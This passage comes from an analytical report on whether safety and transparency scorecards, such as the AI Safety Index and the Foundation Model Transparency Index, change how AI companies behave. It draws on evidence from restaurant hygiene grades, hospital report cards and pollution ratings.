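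This makes gaming harder, but it also raises the cost of a better grade. Suppose graders award the 0.02 points for disclosure and the 0.06 for practice only if a company does both, which takes seven months and costs $350,000. The company will do it only if it values a grade point at more than about $4.4 million. A company that values a point at $3 million would have published its document under the looser rule, but will now do nothing.

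### Ranks and absolute grades

A company that cares about its rank has different incentives from one that cares about its grade. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. The index weights six domains equally, so if Anthropic fell two letters in one of them, say from a B to a D, its score would drop by about 0.33 and it would still come first. If Anthropic cared only about coming first, it could accept that. But it needed just 0.04 more points for a B−, which starts at 2.7, and moving from a B− to a B in one domain would be enough, adding about 0.05.

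xAI would need another 1.36 points to draw level with Google DeepMind. That means improving by more than a full letter in every domain, which no company could do quickly. It has closer targets, since it was 0.22 points behind Alibaba Cloud and 0.05 short of a D−. A rank gives a company a reason to improve when a rival is just ahead or just behind, and a letter grade does so when the next boundary is near.

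Ranks also don't show changes that all the companies make together. If the top three each lost half a point, they would score 2.16, 1.78 and 1.51 and finish in the same order, but their grades would fall to a C, a C− and a D+. If they all adopted the same better safeguard, none of them would move up.

Companies sometimes weaken their safety commitments together. The Future of Life Institute's July report found that the top four companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. A reader who looked only at the ranking would not see this change. Absolute grades can reveal a shared decline, but only if reviewers keep to the same standard. If they start to grade each company against what its competitors now do, the grades will not show the decline either.

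### The case for grading companies

Supporters most often hope for a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer instead of cutting corners to keep up. Anthropic (2026) describes this as one of its reasons for publishing a safety framework in 2023, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is Anthropic's own account, and it describes a company setting an example without a grader. A scorecard adds an outside judgement of who is ahead, so a company can't establish its lead just by claiming it.

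Anthropic's latest framework gives such judgements a possible use. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company now promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. A scorecard that identified a better safeguard at another company would give staff and critics grounds to ask whether Anthropic was keeping this promise. The "at similar cost" condition limits the promise to cheaper improvements, as the model would predict.

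Scorecards also save outsiders work. Without one, a journalist comparing nine companies would have to read nine sets of frameworks, model cards and research papers, and would still lack the answers that companies give only to the index's survey. Weil and colleagues write that some simple formats, such as hygiene grades for restaurants, have proved highly effective. But few people can change their AI supplier as easily as a diner can choose another restaurant.

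Scorecard publishers also tell companies what to fix. For each company, the Future of Life Institute lists improvements that it thinks would take "relatively modest effort". That is plausible for its request that Z.ai publish a whistleblower policy, but less plausible for its requests that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group and that Anthropic restore its pause commitment. A company that wants a better grade will probably start with easier requests like the one to Z.ai.

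A published grade may help employees who already want a change, such as a safety team, show that they are not alone in their concern. It is a weaker tool than a condition the company must meet before launching a model, because a company can launch a model whatever grade it has. Anthropic writes that its own framework acted as an "internal forcing function" because it made safeguards a condition of launch. To meet that condition, the company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

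Lawmakers can also reuse the graders' criteria. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onward. The promises did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Anyone drafting a safety law faces the same difficulty. Legislation already refers to companies' safety frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a well-defined criterion for what a framework should contain could become a legal requirement for every company.

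### The case against, and how supporters can reply

**Companies can game the grades.** Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that once people have to meet a metric, they optimise it and lose sight of the outcome it was supposed to measure. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, and they acknowledge that this gives companies control over their own scores. Publishers can rely more on evidence that companies do not control, such as outside tests, court records and testimony from former staff. Auditors with inside access could go further. Both remedies are slower and more expensive than reading public documents, and gaming remains a serious problem for scorecards based mainly on companies' own documents.

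**The best company in a weak group can look safe.** One of the index's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although they hardly differ on the largest risks. Absolute grades help correct that impression for anyone who reads them. In July 2026, no company got more than a C+ overall or a D+ for existential safety. But a company can advertise that it ranked first and leave out the C+, and publishers cannot prevent that.

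**Graders impose their own priorities.** In the 2023 comparison by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, Meta came last with 48%, losing marks mainly on securing model weights and preventing misuse. Meta published the weights of its models for anyone to download, and the group acknowledged that its marks touched on a heated debate about whether companies should do this. People who think open release helps outsiders find flaws could see the low score as a penalty for disagreeing with the graders. In reply, the group published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed. This answers much of the objection, but the AI Safety Index is more exposed to it because its reviews are confidential.

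**Careful companies may be criticized for what they disclose, or graded lower for what they keep secret.** OpenAI drew criticism for what it admitted about the timing of its external tests. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Some of these may have had good protection that they preferred not to describe to potential thieves. Overall, though, openness seems to help a company's grade, even when it brings bad press. The Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to how little the rest disclosed. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably say more about their conduct without harming their security or their business.

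**Competition to build better models matters more than reputation.** Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, while it ranked first in the index. Semafor quoted an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that falling behind would be bad for safety. No plausible grade could offset the disadvantage of stopping development while rivals continued.

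Supporters can answer that most safety measures burden a company far less than a pause would. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it dropped the commitment. A grade might still change a decision about a few months of staff time, such as whether to hire an outside tester. This reply is convincing for the less burdensome measures, but it implies that scorecards have the least influence on the measures that would slow a company down most.

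**Grades may delay binding rules.** Wang and colleagues warn that a company's public promise can create an illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. A scorecard could strengthen that illusion by making the voluntary system look supervised. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), an Axios report on the July index, observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments put a durable alternative in place.

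The graders do not present their work as a substitute for law. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded from their comparison that regulation was needed, and several jurisdictions have since made parts of the voluntary system compulsory. Weil and colleagues think a ban may be more appropriate than publicity where companies' responses would vary and some would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, as with mercury in food. The most extreme risks from AI may be of this kind. If one developer's model could help someone start an epidemic, good grades for eight others would not remove the danger.

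### What would tell the two cases apart

The most informative evidence is which items change after a grade is published. If companies respond only to the score, they will publish policies and answer surveys soon after a scorecard appears, while the more demanding graded items and everything the graders don't measure stay the same or get worse. If grades improve practice, some of the demanding items should improve too, such as outside testing before a model's release or a safety body's power to stop a launch.

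Such changes would be stronger evidence that the grade mattered if they came soon after a company's first grade, came before any law required them, and did not also appear at similar ungraded companies. A poorly graded company with little legal exposure would be a particularly good test, because reputation would be one of its few reasons to act. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, predicted that poorly rated firms would respond most, especially where they could improve cheaply.

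Researchers could also watch what happens when a publisher drops an indicator. A company that had adopted the practice only for the points might let it lapse, while one that had come to value it would continue. If auditors or government testers found stronger safeguards at companies whose grades had risen, that would be better evidence that the companies had changed what they do than any change in the documents the graders read.

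The effect of scorecards on lawmakers needs to be tested separately. If scorecards help bring about regulation, their criteria should appear in bills, and legislators should cite poor grades as a reason to act. If scorecards delay regulation, companies should cite their good grades to argue that no law is needed, and legislators should repeat that argument.

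## Studies of graded firms in other industries

Scorecards cover nearly every frontier developer, so there are few similar ungraded companies to compare with the graded ones. Researchers have found better comparisons among restaurants, hospitals and polluting companies, where grading began in some places before others or covered only some firms.

### Hygiene cards in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but customers had not seen the results. Restaurants that scored 90 or more got an A, those in the 80s got a B, and those in the 70s got a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 displayed the numerical score.

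Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90, mostly because the county changed its scoring rules, which added about 8 points in July 1997 and about 2 in March 1998. Jin and Leslie attribute another 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to the cards in places where restaurants had to post them.

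Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Their scores still rose by 3.25 points. However, most of these cities adopted the rule within a year and owners may have been preparing for it, so the rise may not mean that voluntary posting works almost as well as compulsory posting.

The evidence on scores has two weaknesses. After January 1998 every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so Jin and Leslie mostly had to compare the same restaurants before and after. Inspectors also seem to have become more lenient. Scores were spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards many restaurants got exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors sometimes ignored a violation to spare a restaurant a B. To check whether kitchens had improved, they looked at faults that are hard for an inspector to overlook, such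 as poor ventilation and too few sinks. Points lost for these faults fell by 19%.

The evidence on revenue is stronger, because inspectors visited at random times and some restaurants had cards while others were still waiting for theirs. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once posting was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Those with a B gained 0.7% and those with a C lost 1%, so owners had a financial reason to want an A.

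Where customers see the grade also matters. The conference poster *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the city of San Francisco and the restaurant review site Yelp. When Yelp began to show hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced these intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

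### Whether the cards made anyone healthier

Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles, so people there were not simply going to hospital less. Using their full statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

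This figure became very influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counts nearly 30 jurisdictions that have since adopted restaurant grades, and reports that people cited the figure in 61% of the policy debates the study identified. Weil, Graham and Fung, who made restaurant grading the model for disclosure policy in an earlier book, call hygiene grades highly effective. According to Ho and colleagues, they based that judgement entirely on the Los Angeles evidence.

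Ho and colleagues had accepted the figure too. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle when they noticed that food-related admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect. They looked again at California to find out why the drop had been so visible there. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999, while Ho and colleagues collected records from 1983 to 2009 and added decades of illness reports.

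Longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the cards. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995 and then fell across the region for several years. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced cards that year, they found almost the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its policy.

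They also found a flaw in the original model, which assumed that food-related and other digestive admissions followed the same trend in the comparison counties. In fact, between the years before and after the cards, food-related admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by about 9% in both. The model averaged the two trends in the comparison counties into a single fall of about 5%. Compared with that average, food-related admissions in Los Angeles seemed unusually low and other digestive admissions unusually high. The model attributed both gaps to the cards, giving an estimated reduction of about 24%.

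The estimated effect of compulsory cards is zero for 1995 to 1999 when the analysis uses separate trends for the two kinds of illness and the rest of Southern California as the comparison. The standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. For the longer period from 1993 to 2009, the range is from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. A 20% reduction therefore now looks unlikely, but the cards could have prevented a smaller number of illnesses. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader wrote in an earlier version of the paper that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

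In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline in Los Angeles is not significantly different from the decline in the rest of Southern California. The decline is still pronounced relative to central and northern California, and they suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have led to improvements in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak is the better explanation, because salmonella rates were already falling in 1996 and it would be odd for a Los Angeles rule to have helped Orange County more than Los Angeles.

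Nobody in this exchange re-examined the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. Restaurants probably became somewhat cleaner, but it is not known whether fewer people fell ill as a result. Los Angeles had thousands of restaurants and more than 300 food-related hospital admissions a year, yet one outbreak was enough to mislead the researchers. If incidents fell at nine AI companies after a new edition of a scorecard, that would be much weaker evidence that the scorecard had worked.

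### Heart surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. They adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad merely for taking difficult cases. But surgeons learn things from examining patients that the records leave out, and could improve their published figures by operating on fewer of the patients most likely to die.

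A hospital can lower its surgical death rate by turning away sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. In an invented example, a hospital sees 80 healthier patients and 20 sicker ones. Surgery kills 2% of the healthier patients and 15% of the sicker ones, but 25% of the sicker patients die without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 4.6 deaths in 100 operations. If it turns away ten of the sicker patients, it can expect 3.1 deaths in 90 operations, and its death rate falls from 4.6% to 3.4%. But it can also expect 2.5 deaths among the ten it turned away, for a total of 5.6 deaths among the 100 patients.

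Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a way to detect this. Besides people who had surgery, they followed elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, about 1.77 million of them across the United States from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. The group compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in the other states. They measured how ill patients had been beforehand by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year.

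By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 4% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients did not become healthier, so the change came from surgeons' choice of patients. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients were also less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative, which widens the blocked artery without open surgery. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier bypass candidates.

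The rate at which sicker patients returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier studies had done, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had credited the report cards with a dramatic improvement in care based on similar results, but at least part of that improvement came from the change in who had the operation.

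The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough sign of quality. The study covers at most the first four years, and hospitals may have improved later. It also depends on only two states, so some other local change could have affected the results. When the researchers compared these states only with neighbouring New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland, the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the harm to sicker patients was still large.

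California and Wisconsin published death rates for whole illnesses rather than for operations. A hospital cannot improve such a rate just by refusing to operate, because the rate still includes patients who don't have surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of a shift towards healthier patients in these two states, and heart failure rates there fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. They doubt that these report cards had much influence on treatment, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of measure explains the results.

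AI companies have similar opportunities to choose their cases. A scorecard that assesses a company's flagship model gives the company no credit for care with a model that only its staff use. A company can also skip a test if it fears a bad result. The Future of Life Institute reduces that temptation by giving credit for completed tests, but a company may still expect an alarming result to do it more harm than a missing one. The equivalent of following all heart attack patients would be to track harm from everything a company builds, including unreleased models.

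### Companies rated on pollution

KLD Research & Analytics, a private firm, rated large American companies on their environmental and social records, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. Like the publishers of AI scorecards, it could not order a company to do anything.

Chatterji and Toffel studied how several hundred firms responded when KLD extended its ratings to more companies. The expansion was a good test because the newly rated firms had not asked for a rating. The researchers concluded that a firm's response depends partly on how cheaply it can improve and how much it has to gain.

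Sharkey and Bromley (2015) used KLD's environmental ratings to study how ratings affect both rated companies and their rivals. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, they tracked the pounds of toxic emissions companies released each year and compared companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 with others that it left unrated. Companies responded to being rated whether the rating was good or bad. A company's emissions also often fell when more of its peers were rated, although the size of this effect depended on the company's own rating and, in many cases, on its competitors and regulators. Sharkey and Bromley argue that ratings may affect even unrated companies.

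If unrated companies also change in response to ratings, a simple comparison of rated and unrated companies will underestimate the effect. The same problem would arise in a comparison of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index with a developer outside it. Staff at the ungraded company can read the index too, and may expect their company to be in the next edition.

A good rating can have the opposite effect from a bad one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. The researchers had expected ratings to encourage improvement. Managers may have relaxed once they knew they were ahead.

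Chance may also explain part of this pattern. If a company's emissions vary from year to year and KLD rates it after an unusually clean year, the next year will probably be dirtier, whether or not anyone rated the company. Likewise, a company rated poorly after a bad year will tend to improve. Researchers can allow for this by comparing rated companies with unrated ones that had equally good or bad years, but comparing them with unrated companies in general is not enough. The same problem arises whenever a company with an F on an AI scorecard does better in the next edition.

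Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while it ranked first, which might look like complacency, but rivals with lower grades weakened theirs too.

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel tested how well KLD's ratings measured performance by comparing them with companies' later pollution and violations of environmental rules. KLD listed "concerns" and "strengths" for each company. Companies with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules, but the strengths did not accurately predict either. A company that responded to its rating by collecting strengths could therefore have looked better to investors without becoming cleaner. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD was not making the best use of public data.

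This is a reason for AI scorecards to give a company's past failures more weight than its stated merits. The AI Safety Index reviewers already do some of this when they compare whistleblowing records with written policies. But they can only count failures that outsiders find out about.

### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

Restaurant hygiene seems to have been unusually well suited to grading. Ho and colleagues mention research in which report cards had only a minimal effect on whether patients chose better nursing homes, and a study in which the effect of school grades on house prices shrank over time. Jin and Leslie cite a study in which a free service that informed parents about the quality of child care had no effect on that quality.

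The table lists conditions that seem to have helped grades work, or whose absence caused trouble. Of these studies, only the San Francisco project, which changed how customers saw the scores, varied one condition while keeping the others the same, so the list is an inference from a few cases.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Graders inspect the firm | County inspectors visited Los Angeles kitchens at random times | No. Publishers rely on public documents, outside tests and companies' own answers |
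| Buyers see the grade when they choose | Cards in restaurant windows, scores on Yelp | No. Readers find the grades in reports and news stories |
| Buyers have easy substitutes | Diners can walk to another restaurant | Partly. The top three companies can replace one another, but their grades are close |
| A better grade brings in money | Restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more | Unknown |
| Firms can improve cheaply | Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response where improvement was cheap | Partly. Publishing a policy is cheap, but delaying a model is not |
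| A regulator backs the grade | Los Angeles County could close a restaurant after two very low scores | No, although laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of the same things |
| Most rivals have grades too | Emissions often fell when more of a company's peers had ratings | Yes |
| Firms cannot choose which cases count | Surgeons could, and sicker patients suffered | No. Companies decide which models to release and which optional tests to run |
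| Researchers can measure harm separately from the grade | Hospital admissions, toxic emissions | Mostly not. Outsiders learn of many incidents only if the company reports them |

Whether a graded company changes its practices or only its disclosures probably depends most on whether inspectors visit in person. A Los Angeles restaurant could not get an A by publishing a cleaning policy, because the inspector looked at the kitchen. The owner had to clean it or hope for leniency. Graders of AI companies usually cannot observe the companies' safety practices directly.

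The two conditions about buyers may be easier to change than the lack of inspection. A government department that buys AI services could print each supplier's grade next to its price on the form officials use to choose a supplier. This would matter most when grades are far apart, as they are for OpenAI and xAI.

Companies responded to KLD's ratings even though KLD had no official powers, which makes the ratings the closest precedent for AI scorecards. But researchers could measure that response by the pounds of toxic emissions from each company each year. AI companies publish no comparable figure for the danger their models pose.

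## Transparency scores since 2023: what companies disclosed after being ranked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of how AI companies behave after outsiders rank them. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said that companies were becoming less transparent. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025, the latest edition as of early December 2026. These averages are weak evidence that ranking reversed the trend for a while and then stopped working, because the researchers changed how they collected evidence in 2024, changed most of the questions in 2025, and graded a different group of companies each time.

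### Why scores rose in 2024

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information about ten companies. For the second, they asked 19 companies to report on each of the same 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 14 disclosed something that had not been public before. On average, each company gave new information on 16.6 indicators.

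This new information added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Without it, the 14 companies would have averaged about 44. The other 7 points may have come partly from companies pointing to documents that the researchers had missed in 2023, and partly from a change in which companies were scored. Five of the 19 companies declined to file, including Inflection, one of the three lowest scorers in 2023, and the researchers left all five out of the average.

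The new disclosures are the most direct evidence that a scorecard has changed anything at AI companies, because the companies made them in reports the researchers had requested or in documents they updated at the same time. The clearest case is AI21 Labs, which was graded on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions of the scorecard and raised its score from 25 to 75. Its new disclosures included its first model card for Jurassic-2. OpenAI was also graded twice on one model, GPT-4, and gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool was not accurate enough.

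The request for a report seems to have mattered more than the embarrassment of a low rank. Six companies new to the index in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about one point less than the eight that had been ranked before. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with two audits of how much the accuracy of face recognition systems varied between demographic groups. A year after the first audit, the three systems it covered had much smaller gaps, while two systems it had not covered had gaps as large as those three originally had. The comparison between new and returning companies in the index is rough, though, because the newcomers could also read the first edition.

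These disclosures don't show that companies changed their practices. AI21 Labs had finished building Jurassic-2 before the first edition came out, so what it published in 2024 could not change how much energy the training had used. Companies could also earn some points with a single sentence. The average score for data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. Of the companies that said they used them, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid.

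Companies also answered less often as the questions became more demanding. Twelve of the 14 described the risks of their models and eight demonstrated them, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and only four had evaluated deliberate misuse. This is what one would expect if companies start with whatever earns points with the least effort. Still, some of the new disclosures were substantial. The average score for computing power rose from 17% to 51%, and four companies gave energy figures for the first time, although Bommasani and colleagues think such figures could expose companies to legal liability. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing disclosures, a change in practice that affects only how they report.

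### Why the average fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17.2 points in the 2025 edition, mostly because the researchers graded a different set of companies. Five developers that had averaged 62.6 in the 2024 edition were not graded in 2025, and four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2. Losing the five developers accounts for 2.6 points of the overall fall, adding the four new ones accounts for 8.5, and changes in the scores of the other nine account for 6.1.

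| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Filed its own report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not graded | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | not graded | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
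| Mistral | not graded | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Mistral has a large effect on the average for these nine companies. The other eight fell by only about 2 points on average, because big gains at IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other six.

All nine companies filed their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled theirs. Filing gives a company an easy way to publish information that outsiders cannot find. The seven companies that filed in 2025 averaged 54, while the six that did not averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because companies willing to file are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues found that filers averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5 on six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has released its model weights.

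Whether a company filed does not explain very well how far its score fell. Anthropic, which stopped filing but corresponded extensively with the researchers about its draft, lost 5 points, while Meta filed and lost 29. The average score of the seven companies that filed in both years fell from 56.0 to 54.1.

Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies agreeing to file dropped from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, partly because the researchers also approached many companies that had never filed, and none of those agreed. Among the 23 companies approached in 2025, Wan and colleagues name 11 that had filed in 2024. Seven of these filed again, but Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI did not. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said that this type of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses.

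The indicators had also become harder to meet. Only nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. A company could disclose the same things as in 2024 and still lose points. To separate the effect of the new indicators from changes in disclosure, someone would have to score the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators, or compare totals on the nine unchanged ones. Wan and colleagues give examples of changed disclosures instead.

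Only about 6 points of the 17-point fall come from companies that were graded both times, and an unknown part of those 6 comes from harder questions. Treating the whole fall as growing secrecy overstates the change nearly threefold. *MÖVE* (2026), a paper on testing language models for the German public sector, suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. That may be true of some companies, but most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were graded.

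### Information that companies stopped giving

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a change in behaviour than the average score. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text), the computing power it used and the energy this took (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours). It disclosed none of these figures for its newer model, Jamba 1.6, and referred readers to its cloud suppliers' sustainability programmes.

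In its 2024 edition, the index prompted AI21 Labs and Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, to disclose their carbon emissions from training for the first time. A year later, Writer and IBM were the only companies to satisfy all nine indicators on computing power, while AI21 Labs had stopped providing this kind of information.

Larger companies withdrew information too. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. For GPT-4, it had described how its staff and software detected misuse and when it would warn or ban a user, but the o3 system card contains much less about enforcement. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the types of harmful output it tried to prevent, but published no such report for Llama 4. Amazon had said it would notify customers about new versions of a model and give them time to switch.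 For its newer Nova models, however, it said it did not publicly disclose its procedures for handling versions.

In each case, the company withheld information about a new model that it had disclosed about an older one. Wan and colleagues link these reversals to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, where training details are more valuable to competitors. Being ranked did not prevent the reversals, though nothing suggests that the index caused them.

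Some of Mistral's 37-point drop may come from a change in which model was graded, not a change of policy across the company. In 2024 the researchers graded it on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, whose weights Mistral keeps private. Companies chose their own model for grading in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company might pick its most transparent one. Mistral did not file in 2025, so it could not choose its model that year.

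The leading developers still disclose little about computing power. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI satisfied none of the nine indicators on it, and Google satisfied one. Three years after the first edition, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) still urged developers to publish how much computing power they had used to train each model. Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data, a research publication, see this as a simple first step because the companies already know the figure.

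### How companies respond to a draft score

Companies gained 9.7 points on average in 2025 after seeing their draft scores. Some of this gain probably came from correcting grading errors. If a company points to a public document that the graders overlooked, its score rises but the public learns nothing new. The graders' AI agent did find information that their own searches had missed. The graders also changed a few scores because they had applied a criterion inconsistently.

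The rest was influence, meaning that a company published something because of the draft. Wan and colleagues do not report how the 9.7 points divide between the two. Companies gained about one point for every two indicators they updated their disclosures on. In 2024, the researchers recorded new information separately, and it added 14.2 points between the first report and the final score. Some of the 2025 gain probably came from new information too.

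Gaming is a smaller problem for the index than for a safety scorecard, because the index measures only disclosure. IBM was clearly writing for the graders when it put almost all its disclosures in the format of the researchers' sample answers, but readers still got complete answers. A company could game the index more effectively by submitting its best-documented model for grading while most of its customers use another.

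Draft scores can remind companies to publish information they overlooked, but evidently did not give them enough reason to disclose what they had decided to keep secret. Each company learned exactly which facts would earn it more points, and many still refused to give them. Anthropic's final report lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Amazon acknowledges that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google does the same for 30. Google argues that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods.

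### Did the index make companies say more about security?

Wan and colleagues write that the index led some companies to disclose more about how they protect their model weights from theft, which matters for safety. Their evidence is a comparison with Wang and colleagues' study of White House commitments, which found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on this subject by 31 December 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 satisfied an indicator on it.

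The share of companies that had published something doubled, from 31% to 62%, but only six companies were in both studies. Of those six, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published something by the end of 2024, and Meta had published nothing at the time of either study. Only IBM started publishing between the two studies.

Judging by the scores in this part of the index, the other three companies that satisfied the indicator were AI21 Labs, Writer and Mistral. None of them was in the earlier study, so we can't tell from it whether they had already published the information. AI21 Labs and Writer may have first disclosed it in their reports to the index. This is less likely for Mistral, which did not file a report. Nine of the 11 companies that had not disclosed this information in 2024, including Apple, Adobe and Palantir, were not in the 2025 index. Most of the apparent improvement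 therefore comes from comparing different sets of companies.

The two studies also used different criteria. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. No company had published evidence of all three. The index has a single yes-or-no indicator for whether the company discloses the measures it uses to prevent theft or unauthorised release. This indicator was new in 2025, so earlier editions provide no baseline.

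IBM's change is not strong evidence either. The researchers graded IBM on Granite 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, so a thief would have little reason to steal them. The index may well have prompted IBM, and perhaps AI21 Labs and Writer, to describe their security, but a description does not show that the security is better. Wan and colleagues argue more convincingly that other companies could probably disclose enough to satisfy this indicator without helping thieves, since Anthropic and Google both did so while citing security as a reason for withholding other information.

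### Why some companies improved and the largest did not

Wan and colleagues see IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can change what companies do. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, and it was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data and to release code that lets others train and run the model. It also estimated that a Granite 3 model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Writer improved mainly by disclosing more about how people use its model and how it manages risks after release. AI21 Labs finished well above its 2023 score despite the figures it withdrew.

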